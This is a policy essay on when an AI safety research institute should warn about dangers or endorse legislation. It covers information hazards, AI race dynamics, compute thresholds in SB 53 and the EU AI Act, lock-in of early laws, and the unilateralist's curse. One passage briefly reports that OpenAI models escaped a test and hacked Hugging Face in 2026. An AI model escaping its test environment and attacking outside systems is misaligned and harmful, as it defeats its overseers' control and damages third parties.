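By then physicists had accepted the secrecy that Szilard had wanted, and it had given the Soviet Union a clue. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, looked through recent American, British and German journals. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger, so he expected to find other people's work on the subject, but he found no mention of fission. As Physics Today recounts, he correctly inferred that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union needed its own project.

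Flyorov's letter may not have mattered much, though people often tell this story as proof that secrecy defeats itself. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book on Stalin and the bomb in The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet spies had also sent home the British report and news of German work. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the British report had reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin approved a modest research project in September 1942.

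Publicity had also given the Soviet Union clues. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet researchers first learned how far American and German work had advanced from a 1940 article in the *New York Times*. They learned from both the article and the silence that other countries took the subject seriously.

The sudden silence was informative because Flyorov could compare it with the steady flow of papers before the war. Bostrom similarly argues that an enemy who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may decide that the idea must be valuable. If the institute published its results on biological weapons every three months and then stopped, readers would guess that the latest model had produced an alarming result. The institute could avoid this by adopting a rule before it has anything to hide. For example, it could publish only a broad risk rating for biological weapons,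 whatever the result, and give the full findings to the government.

### Warnings and the race to build AI

Most people who build or regulate AI do not want to cause a catastrophe, which makes them more like Roosevelt than al-Zawahiri. A warning could still convince them that the technology is too powerful to leave to a rival.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, calls it "pessimization" when people bring about the opposite of what they want. In his account, early AI safety advocates persuaded many people that machines more capable than humans were possible and dangerous, but had few practical suggestions for reducing the danger. Much of the interest they created therefore went into founding companies to build such machines. Segerie's essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* names OpenAI as an example and partly agrees with the argument.

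Sam Altman's statements support Ngo. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about this threat, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic when he said this, but he was in a position to know whether it was true.

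The race might have happened even without the warnings. Google had bought DeepMind by 2014, and the methods behind today's AI were already beating older ones at recognising images and speech. Large companies had good commercial reasons to invest. The warnings probably brought some founders and money into the field early, but may have had little effect on what happened once AI became profitable.

*“Pessimization” Is Just Ordinary Failure* objects to the concept of pessimization, arguing that ordinary mistakes explain most of what happens to activist movements and that it is better to study those mistakes directly. This advice is useful to a research organisation because almost any project might backfire somehow, so a general fear of backfiring doesn't help it choose between projects. It can do better by asking who will read a particular report and what they are likely to do next.

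Ngo suspects that many tests for dangerous abilities, which are part of the institute's ordinary work, will help companies develop those abilities, since a published test gives engineers something to aim at. If he is right, even an evaluator that does no policy advocacy has to decide which of its tests to publish.

People who warn governments about advanced AI usually claim both that it will be extremely powerful and that its developers may be unable to control it. An official who accepts both claims has a reason to slow everyone down, but one who accepts only the first has a reason to speed up. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Its members already saw China as a rival without AI safety advocates telling them so, but the recommendation shows how naturally a belief that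 AI will be decisive leads to a race. In September 2026, Trump administration officials also had China in mind when they attacked calls for a slowdown.

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

Officials had a chance to respond to both claims in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

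Segerie met ministers' advisers over the following months. He found that Mythos made them take cyberattacks more seriously, but most went no further, and he also heard the objection that it was all hype. He thinks Mythos, together with a meeting between Anthropic and the White House, may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all civil society groups combined. But he says an American executive order almost failed to go through and did not cover biological weapons or loss of control. In the European Union, he saw a big push for sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology, while safety seemed to become even less of a priority.

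This is one advocate's account, but other evidence supports parts of it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Segerie was similarly telling officials that the company's claims were somewhat inflated but the underlying trend was real.

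European interest in sovereignty was also real, but it predated Mythos, and the model at most strengthened an argument that European leaders were already making. Xinhua (November 2026), in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, reported that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wanted at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, and that Europe planned seven very large AI computing centres. The Commission had announced plans for such centres in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos.

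Segerie, writing in July, may have been too gloomy about American officials. By October the Super Intelligence Force in Washington wanted an incident reporting system, which goes beyond cyberattacks. Mythos may have contributed to this, but so may the warnings from industry leaders in September.

Restricting the model may have strengthened the case for sovereignty more than the warning did. When an American company decides which organisations can use a powerful model, other governments have an obvious reason to want their own. Anthropic revealed that the model was valuable by withholding it, much as the physicists had revealed the value of their work when they stopped publishing. The restriction was probably still worth it, because releasing the model freely would have armed attackers.

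### Whether one more warning makes a difference

Advocates can reply that companies already advertise the abilities that research organisations warn about, and have a larger audience and better access to officials. Segerie cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, of the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12 and academics had one. A minister who never meets a research organisation will still hear from people selling AI that it is powerful. The institute can add evidence that developers cannot fully control their models, which is less useful to anyone who wants to win a race.

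Advocates also argue that attention to AI is already too high for another warning to make much difference. This is hard to reconcile with Segerie's main complaint, that most of the policymakers who matter have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If he is right, a warning would be news to them, which is a good reason to give it but also means it could still backfire. Many voters are worried about AI, but few consider it a top priority. In June 2025, 47 per cent of people told YouGov that AI would affect society negatively, up from 34 per cent six months earlier. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1 per cent mentioned AI.

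Segerie replies to Ngo that raising awareness does harm mainly when advocates have nothing to ask for, and that they now have many clear requests. One is for governments to support enforcement of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Such a request gives an alarmed official something to do besides joining a race.

But Einstein and Szilard also made clear requests, and theirs were for uranium and faster experiments. A request is safer if granting it would reduce the danger even when the official has misunderstood or forgotten the reason for it. For example, if a minister who worries only about hackers requires outside tests of AI models, the testers can look for other dangers as well. Paying for a national AI model instead would add another competitor to the race.

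### What to ask before giving a warning

An organisation should first ask what share of the people who could reduce the danger, and what share of those who could increase it, do not yet know about it. Suppose a warning would reach all the relevant legislators and all the capable attackers, and that 60 per cent of the legislators but only 5 per cent of the attackers had never heard of the danger. The warning would do more good than harm unless the harm from informing all the attackers were at least 12 times the good from informing all the legislators (0.60 ÷ 0.05). If 60 per cent of both groups were unaware, the warning would be worthwhile only if the good from informing all the legislators were greater than the harm from informing all the attackers. Nobody can measure these shares exactly, but an organisation can often tell whether a danger is common knowledge among attackers and still unfamiliar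 to legislators.

The risk from a warning also depends on whether people can act on it. Al-Qaeda learned that anthrax might be a good weapon but could not find anyone able to make it. Lack of expertise will be less of an obstacle if AI models can supply it, and a warning that they can is a hint to people who need it. Governments and large companies already have the expertise, so the risk from them depends on whether the warning makes them want to use it.

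A private briefing can sometimes achieve as much as a public warning. The institute could describe an attack on water systems to a few members of the committee and leave it out of the public hearing. But private information can leak, as when the British report on the bomb reached Moscow about three months after its completion. Privacy also doesn't stop the listener from overreacting, as the letter to Roosevelt showed. And the danger stays secret only as long as every other group that knows about it stays quiet.

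Advocates can often leave the dangerous details out of their message. To support the senator's bill, the institute needs to show that outside testers find serious problems that developers miss. It does not need to say what those problems are or how easy they would be to exploit. Legislators may reasonably refuse to take this on trust, so the institute could show its full results to a government agency and ask it to confirm publicly that they are sound.

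Some policies are impossible to explain without naming the danger. Anyone arguing that companies selling synthetic DNA should check their orders has to mention that a customer might want to make a pathogen. But advocates have made this point for years, so anyone likely to misuse the idea has had plenty of chances to hear it, and the United States still does not require all such companies to check.

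## How early policies and framings become hard to change

A warning can reach the right people and help no attacker, yet still lead to a poor law that is hard to correct even a year later. Suppose the senator's bill named three dangers for outside testers to look for, and a fourth soon turned out to be worse. By then, companies, officials and testers might all have reasons to keep the law as it is, and the institute would have helped create those reasons.

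### Why policies stick

The political scientist Paul Pierson used path dependence, an idea from economics, to explain why early policies become hard to change. Each step along a path makes it easier to continue and harder to turn back, which is how an inferior technology can keep dominating a market. Pierson thought politics was even more prone to this because bad laws face no market competition, voters struggle to trace a law's effects, and politicians have little reason to make sacrifices now for a reform whose benefits will arrive after they leave office.

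A law requiring outside tests of AI models would become hard to change for several reasons. Companies would hire staff and write software for the tests it named, and would then resist paying for different ones. The agency in charge would have a budget to protect. Testers, possibly including the institute, would earn money from the law. Other states would copy the text because that is easier than writing their own definitions. Legislators who had voted for the law might decide that they had dealt with AI.

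Policies take time to become hard to change. Pierson compared what happened to state pensions under Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, who both wanted to cut spending on them. Britain's earnings-related scheme had started only in 1978, so few people had built up large claims, and Thatcher's government cut it heavily in 1986. American Social Security had paid monthly pensions since 1940. Workers' taxes funded current retirees' pensions, so a switch to private saving would have made one generation pay for both those pensions and its own, and Reagan kept the basic structure. If AI laws behave like pensions, a testing law will be much easier to rewrite in its second year than in its twentieth.

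Some laws don't last. In 1986 Congress closed many tax loopholes in return for lower rates, but later Congresses opened new ones. The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to such reforms and found that they tend to last when they create groups with a reason to defend them. A weak AI law that suits the companies could therefore outlast a strong one that few groups would defend.

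### Whether to wait until the technology is clearer

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time people know the harm, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes will show up early and cost little to correct.

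*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the same problem for AI. Governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too soon, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they delay. SB 53 partly addresses this by making companies disclose how they manage risk, which gives legislators better evidence for the next law. But according to the report, California's first decisions about how to apply SB 53, such as how much detail to demand from companies, will probably shape the state's approach for years.

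The policy analyst Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan and now works at OpenAI, has argued against regulating early. Because he expects AI to change society a great deal, he fears that institutions designed too soon would lock in a bad arrangement. Recent history partly supports his view. Many AI laws proposed in 2023 were based on the assumption that a model's abilities came mainly from the size of its initial training run. Within about a year, developers were also getting large gains from later stages of training and from letting models reason for longer before they answered.

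Ball supports some early rules. In 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for AI companies to disclose more about their most advanced models, and Ball later advised on the Carnegie report. Disclosure rules are close to what Collingridge recommended, because a legislature can easily repeal them and learns something while they are in force.

Green-Lowe responds to people who want to wait by arguing that a law still protects people until it becomes obsolete. If a law prevented an AI-assisted pandemic in 2028, hardly anyone would regret passing it, even if it had stopped working by 2032. He also doubts that writing a durable law will get easier, because he expects AI to change even faster in future. He thinks delay makes sense only if later advocates could write a more durable law, or if today's law would go out of date so quickly that it did more harm than good.

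An obsolete law may also do no harm itself but take the place of a better one. Hashim (2026) made this objection in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, about a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in October. Hashim thought the draft much weaker than a rival bill from members of Congress, and feared that passing it would close a policy window that was wide open. Green-Lowe's argument works well against someone who would rather have no law, but an institute may be choosing between a weak law this year and a chance of a strong one later.

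### Compute thresholds

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers. Nobody can measure danger directly, so legislators have often used the amount of training computation instead, counted in basic arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins, and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. The table shows four versions of the rule.

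| Law or order | Threshold in operations | Who could change the figure | Whether anyone has |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | The Commerce Department | No, and Trump revoked the order |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The European Commission | Apparently not |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26, plus a cost test | A state agency | It never took effect |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | The legislature | Apparently not |

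The US order told the Commerce Department to set its own definition and keep it up to date. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 threshold, but never finalized it. The order has since been revoked, but California's law still uses the figure. In Europe, a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The Commission can also add models below that threshold, so a badly chosen number does less damage there than in a law that relies on the number alone.

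California's legislators gave regulators less power over the coverage threshold with each version of the legislation. *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. In the summer of 2025, SB 53 still let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California Assembly analysis. By September, the Department of Technology could only offer the legislature guidance, according to a later Assembly analysis. The final law requires the department to review the definitions every year, but its first report is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

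That report has become more urgent. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that these included some that had advanced the frontier. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an Anthropic researcher confirmed that the figure included the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. One commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the very largest Claude models to have used more.

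SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new model above the threshold before releasing it. Many of the year's leading models were apparently below it. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework if even one of its models had crossed the threshold. But the threshold will cover fewer and fewer models if training keeps getting more efficient. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach the same level of ability, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 10^25 in two years. It would then be exempt even though the law had not changed.

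Lowering the figure to 10^25 would help for a while but would bring in more small companies over time. Anthropic's draft federal bill used 10^25, and David Sacks complained that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross any fixed threshold, while the most skilful developers may stay under it. SB 53 partly addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

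The annual review may not move California away from compute thresholds. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can check. A measure of computation does well on the first two. A test of what a finished model can do might be a better guide to danger, but nobody can run it before training. The department must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere, so if other governments have copied the 10^26 threshold, that would be a reason for California to keep it.

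Switching to another measure could also entrench a new mistake. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies use pretraining loss to help set common limits. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, but not the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A law that relied on loss alone would have the same weakness as the proposals of 2023.

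If the senator's bill borrowed California's definition, it might not require testing for many of the models the institute most wants to test. The institute understands this problem better than most legislators and could ask for a different definition whether or not it endorsed the bill.

### Laws that changed after adoption

The EU has already loosened the AI Act by delaying its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. Parliament approved the delay in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval the same month.

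One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards for how to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the next one, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard. Advocates can easily overlook the work of developing standards once a law is adopted, and technical research organisations are well placed to help with it.

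The amendment also tightened the Act by banning "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to the Parliament's announcement, *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures* (2026). The rules for the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and had only bought Brussels time. Raposo wanted the law to demand less, and from that point of view the Act is proving quite hard to change, because legislators moved its dates but kept its structure.

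California, by contrast, has been moving to strengthen its first AI safety law, SB 53. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, and SB 53 did not cover the incident. Wiener called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed much tougher rules. Companies would have to follow state safety standards and undergo independent testing throughout a model's development. The state would be able to order an emergency shutdown or limit how far companies let AI design its successors.

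Fourteen months after signing SB 53, a weak law, Newsom proposed measures that in some ways went further than the bill he had vetoed. California had evidently not decided that the problem was solved. But these are still proposals, and it took a serious incident to prompt them. By then, other states had also copied the weaker version. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in New York and Illinois that, like SB 53, rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Three legislatures would now have to act to strengthen all of these laws.

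### How framings stick

People can also keep describing a problem in the same way after that description has stopped being useful. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch objects to organising AI policy around superintelligence. The group takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that people who start by assuming superintelligence might arrive come to treat its arrival as a fact that every other policy must fit around. Governments then ask how to make superintelligence safe and forget to ask which AI systems anyone should build.

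Loi and colleagues think the framing is hard to dislodge because it looks neutral. Nearly everyone opposes human extinction, and a small chance of losing a vast number of future lives outweighs almost anything else in a calculation. Harm to people's dignity or rights is harder to count, so it tends to be left out. The probabilities come from polls of experts about something that has never happened, so they are much less reliable than they look. Companies also have a reason to like the framing, because work on distant risks lets them appear responsible without threatening their profits.

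Compute thresholds lend this argument some support. A law that covers only the largest models does not cover a small program that wrongly denies people benefits. SB 53 defines catastrophic risks as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply without assessing an attack that might kill 40 people. Officials who have organised their work around such a definition may find it difficult to take up other harms.

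But governments have not had to choose a single framing for all their AI laws. The AI Act covers both hiring software and the most capable models, and California has separate laws on chatbots, deepfakes and privacy. Not everyone who warns about superintelligence thinks it is inevitable, either. Some campaigners want to prevent anyone from building it, and Newsom's proposal to limit self-improving AI is based on the idea that a state can restrict one route to it. The objection applies better to executives such as Altman, whom the paper quotes announcing that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence.

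Organisations also find it hard to change their framings. Leicht gives the example of the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand and could not easily take up another after it won. A research organisation that becomes famous for a single proposal may have similar trouble.

### A model of acting now or waiting

A simple model with invented numbers helps show when the risk of lock-in is a good reason to wait. Suppose the institute can help pass a weak testing law now, and the law would do 2 units of good in its first few years. The law then has a 0.6 chance of staying in place and doing only 1 more unit, and a 0.4 chance that the legislature replaces it with a much better law worth 10. Acting now is worth 2 + (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 10) = 6.6 units.

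Waiting does no good at first and is worth 10 only if a second policy window opens, so it is better than acting only if the chance of a second window is above 0.66. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of acting now | Waiting is better if the chance of a second window exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| The weak law sticks with a chance of 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.39 |
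| The weak law sticks with a chance of 0.3 | 9.3 | 0.93 |
| The weak law does no good at first | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| The weak law does 5 units of harm if it sticks | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| The better law is worth only 7 | 5.4 | 0.77 |

Waiting looks best when the early law would probably last and would do harm if it did. An institute has a much weaker reason to wait if it merely expects the law to be disappointing.

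The model treats the chance of replacing a weak law and the chance of a second policy window as unrelated, but replacing a law also requires a window. Suppose the better law had the same chance, p, of passing whether or not the weak law was in place. Acting now would be worth 2 + (1 − p) + 10p, or 3 + 9p, and waiting would be worth 10p, so acting would be better for every possible value of p. Someone who wants to wait therefore has to show that the weak law would make the better one less likely. Even if the weak law made the better one impossible, acting would be worth 3, and waiting would be better only if the better law's chance of passing without the weak law were above 0.30.

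In California, early efforts seem to have made later ones more likely, since the fight over SB 1047 led to SB 53, which gave the state a law it could strengthen. A federal law that overrode state laws would be more dangerous because it could block improvements in 50 legislatures as well as in Congress. An institute could therefore reasonably support a weak state law but oppose an equally weak federal law of this kind.

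### Expiry dates and reviews

Advocates can try to reduce lock-in by asking for a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Delay normally helps the people who like an existing law, but under a sunset clause it helps those who want the law to end.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave security agencies wider power to collect business records, with an expiry date, and then renewed that power several times. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how the government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, as another expiry date approached. The deadline probably helped, but so did the new evidence and public anger. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 under its ten-year limit, and its supporters have never managed to bring it back.

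In the model, a sunset clause is useful only if it makes a better law more likely. If the clause cut the chance that the weak law survives unchanged from 0.6 to 0.3, raised the chance of a better law from 0.4 to 0.5, and left a 0.2 chance of no law, acting now would be worth 2 + 0.3 + 5 = 7.3, up from 6.6 without the clause. But if the chance of a better law stayed at 0.4, and the weak law had a 0.3 chance each of surviving and lapsing, the total would fall to 6.3. When opponents have the votes to block renewal, a sunset clause may just give them a second chance to get rid of the law.

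A review date is safer than an expiry date because the law continues if nobody acts, but that also puts less pressure on legislators. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new threshold every January, and the legislature can ignore it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* still treats the value of SB 53 as depending partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of the frontier.

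Regulators can act faster if the law lets them change technical details themselves. CAIP's model legislation would have set up an office to revise the bill's compute thresholds. It would also have let any citizen ask the office to deal with a new threat and receive an answer. But companies can lobby regulators too, often with less publicity, and a regulator that can tighten a threshold can usually relax it. Regulators may also leave a threshold unchanged, as the Commerce Department and apparently the European Commission have done despite having the power to change it.

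The institute could ask the senator to treat parts of the bill differently. The duty to allow outside testing could be permanent, since few people expect it to become pointless. The list of dangers and the definition of a covered model could go in regulations, and each year an agency would have to revise them or publish its reasons for leaving them unchanged. An expiry date makes most sense for a clause that prevents other people from acting. For example, the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would override state laws on the development of AI models for only three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). After that, anyone who wanted to keep overriding those laws would have to persuade Congress again.

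## Criteria for deciding, with a worked example

Before answering the senator, the institute can check seven things about the bill and its own position. Staff could learn something useful about each in a week or two.

| What to check | Favours advocacy | Favours restraint | Evidence to gather first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the policy helps | Experts who disagree about much else expect it to help | Experts disagree about whether it would do good or harm | Pay a few outsiders to argue that it would do harm |
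| Counterfactual effect | A few undecided people want this organisation's view | Many similar groups have spoken, or the votes are settled | Vote counts from the sponsor and from someone who opposes the bill |
| Whether the window will return | The next chance is years away | The legislature takes up the subject every year | The legislative calendar and the fate of earlier bills |
| How contested the solution is | Politicians from both parties support it | One party's leaders have made it their cause | Lists of sponsors and opponents, and polls that mention the costs |
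| What attention it would draw | Potential attackers already know about the danger | The argument depends on a detail they lack | A security specialist's reading of the draft statement |
| How reversible the policy is | An agency can correct mistakes | It blocks other laws or creates strong defenders | The bill's amendment clauses and the history of similar laws |
| Who else pays for a mistake | Mainly the organisation itself | Other groups in the field, or the public | The views of those other groups |

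The answers in the first two rows multiply, so it would be a mistake to count the rows that favour each side. Advocacy achieves nothing if the organisation has no influence, however sure it is that the policy is good, and it achieves nothing on average if the policy is as likely to do harm as good. When either answer is close to zero, the other rows can only add reasons to stay out.

An organisation also has to consider how soon the window for passing a law will close together with how easily the law could be reversed. In the earlier model of acting now or waiting, a closing window is a weaker reason to support a law that would block better ones.

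If experts disagree about a solution, the institute needs more research. If only political parties disagree, it should find a co-sponsor from the other side or let somebody else make the case.

The people with the best information often want a particular answer. The senator's staff know who is undecided, but they want the endorsement and tend to exaggerate what it could achieve. Also consulting an aide to a legislator who dislikes the bill can correct for this.

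### When any one group can act

Asking other groups matters most when several of them could launch the same campaign. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why good intentions are not enough in such cases. Suppose several groups want the same outcome, and any of them can act without the others. Each estimates the value of acting, with some random error, and acts if its estimate is positive. The action then happens whenever the highest estimate is positive, even if the average is well below zero.

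Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a few rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N groups has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful campaign to be good, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups and a 10 per cent chance of error, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. It would be 41 per cent with five groups and 88 per cent with twenty. The risk grows with the number of groups even if each group is just as careful.

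This calculation assumes that the groups err independently. Organisations working on AI safety often read the same papers and take advice from the same people, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, the chance of a harmful campaign would be only 10 per cent, but all ten groups would support any harmful campaign, leaving none to object.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is for groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigns on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, gives an example of how much this could help. If criticism from colleagues and other organisations cuts each group's chance of error from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten groups launches the harmful campaign falls from 65 per cent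 to 26 per cent.

The second remedy works even if the groups cannot talk to one another. Each group asks what the campaign would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. That would mean everyone else had considered the idea and rejected it, which is evidence against it. In one of the paper's examples, actions are as likely to be good as bad, and the groups' errors are about as large as the real differences in value. A group on its own should act on any positive estimate. If there are two groups, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four groups, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

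The third is to let the wider group decide, while remaining free to disagree. The groups could hold a vote, or each could act only if it expected a majority to approve. If ten groups each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly supporting a harmful campaign, six or more would support it only about once in 7,000 cases. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after agreeing on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

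A majority can also be wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the occasions when acting alone worked out well and forget the rest. They also suggest letting outsiders vote, since many members of the public might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Anyone who objects should therefore have to name the harm they expect.

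*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that the result depends on groups failing to allow for the problem. In practice, people seem to allow for it only partly. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants usually acted alone too often, but they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them more careful when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

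The curse is a stronger argument against advocacy when one organisation can do irreversible harm alone, for example by revealing a dangerous idea or running an advertisement that enrages a party's leaders. One organisation cannot pass a bill alone, so if the institute wrongly endorses the senator's bill, legislators, companies and other experts still have a chance to stop it. The institute should be most cautious about harms it could cause without anyone else's consent, such as damage to other evaluators' reputations.

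### When any one group can block

The same calculation applies when every group has a veto. If ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good campaign harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Someone with a veto should ask what the proposal would be worth if everybody else supported it.

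Hilton, writing as weeatquince, worried that funders' use of outside advisers made it harder for policy projects to get funded. If advisers object to different things, a project has to clear a higher bar than any one of them would set. Suppose a funder consults two experts, each of whom would reject three in ten good projects, for unrelated reasons. If either can veto a project, together they would block about half of the good ones (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

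A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts and generally funded a project if one of its managers was excited about it. But the manager accepted that a negative opinion from an expert on policy or biological risks would probably be decisive, and that the fund might consult more experts about policy than about other subjects.

An organisation can avoid both dangers by asking other groups for reasons rather than permission. The institute could send its draft endorsement to five other groups and give them a week to describe any specific harm they expect. It should change its mind if even one group raises a new and serious objection, but not if all five are only vaguely uneasy.

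### Endorse, testify or stay out

Suppose passing the senator's bill would be worth 100 units of good, and the institute's endorsement would raise the chance of passage by 3 percentage points. The endorsement would then be worth 3 units before subtracting any downsides. These numbers and the ones below are invented, but each comes from assumptions the institute could question.

- **Credibility, 2 units.** The institute's research would otherwise contribute 20 units to later decisions, and the endorsement reduces its influence on them by a tenth.
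- **Polarisation, 0.8 units.** There is a 1 per cent chance that the endorsement helps turn one party against outside testing, which would cost 80 units.
- **Lock-in, 0.5 units.** If the bill passes, its flaws may become entrenched, at an average cost of about 17 units. The endorsement makes this 3 points more likely.

Endorsing the bill is therefore worth 3 − 2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.3 units, slightly worse than doing nothing. The institute could instead give technical testimony that explains what outside testers find and developers miss, without telling legislators how to vote. If testifying raised the chance of passage by 2 points and had downsides totalling 0.6 units, it would be worth 1.4 units. The example treats endorsement and testimony as alternatives because a witness who has endorsed the bill no longer looks neutral.

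The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of endorsing | Value of testifying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −0.3 | +1.4 | Testify |
| Endorsing adds 8 points, not 3 | +4.7 | +1.4 | Endorse |
| Endorsing costs 0.5 in credibility, not 2 | +1.2 | +1.4 | Testify, narrowly |
| Endorsing has no polarisation cost | +0.5 | +1.4 | Testify |
| Endorsing has no lock-in cost | +0.2 | +1.4 | Testify |
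| Passage is worth 300, not 100 | +5.7 | +5.4 | Endorse, narrowly |
| Passage is worth 10, not 100 | −3.0 | −0.4 | Neither |

The estimates of polarisation and lock-in do not affect the choice here, even if the institute sets either to zero. The choice depends mostly on how far an endorsement would change the bill's chance of passage and how much good the bill would do. If the endorsement added 8 points to the chance of passage, the expected loss from lock-in should, strictly speaking, rise too, because the bill would be more likely to pass. That would reduce the endorsement's value from 4.7 to about 3.9, still much better than testifying.

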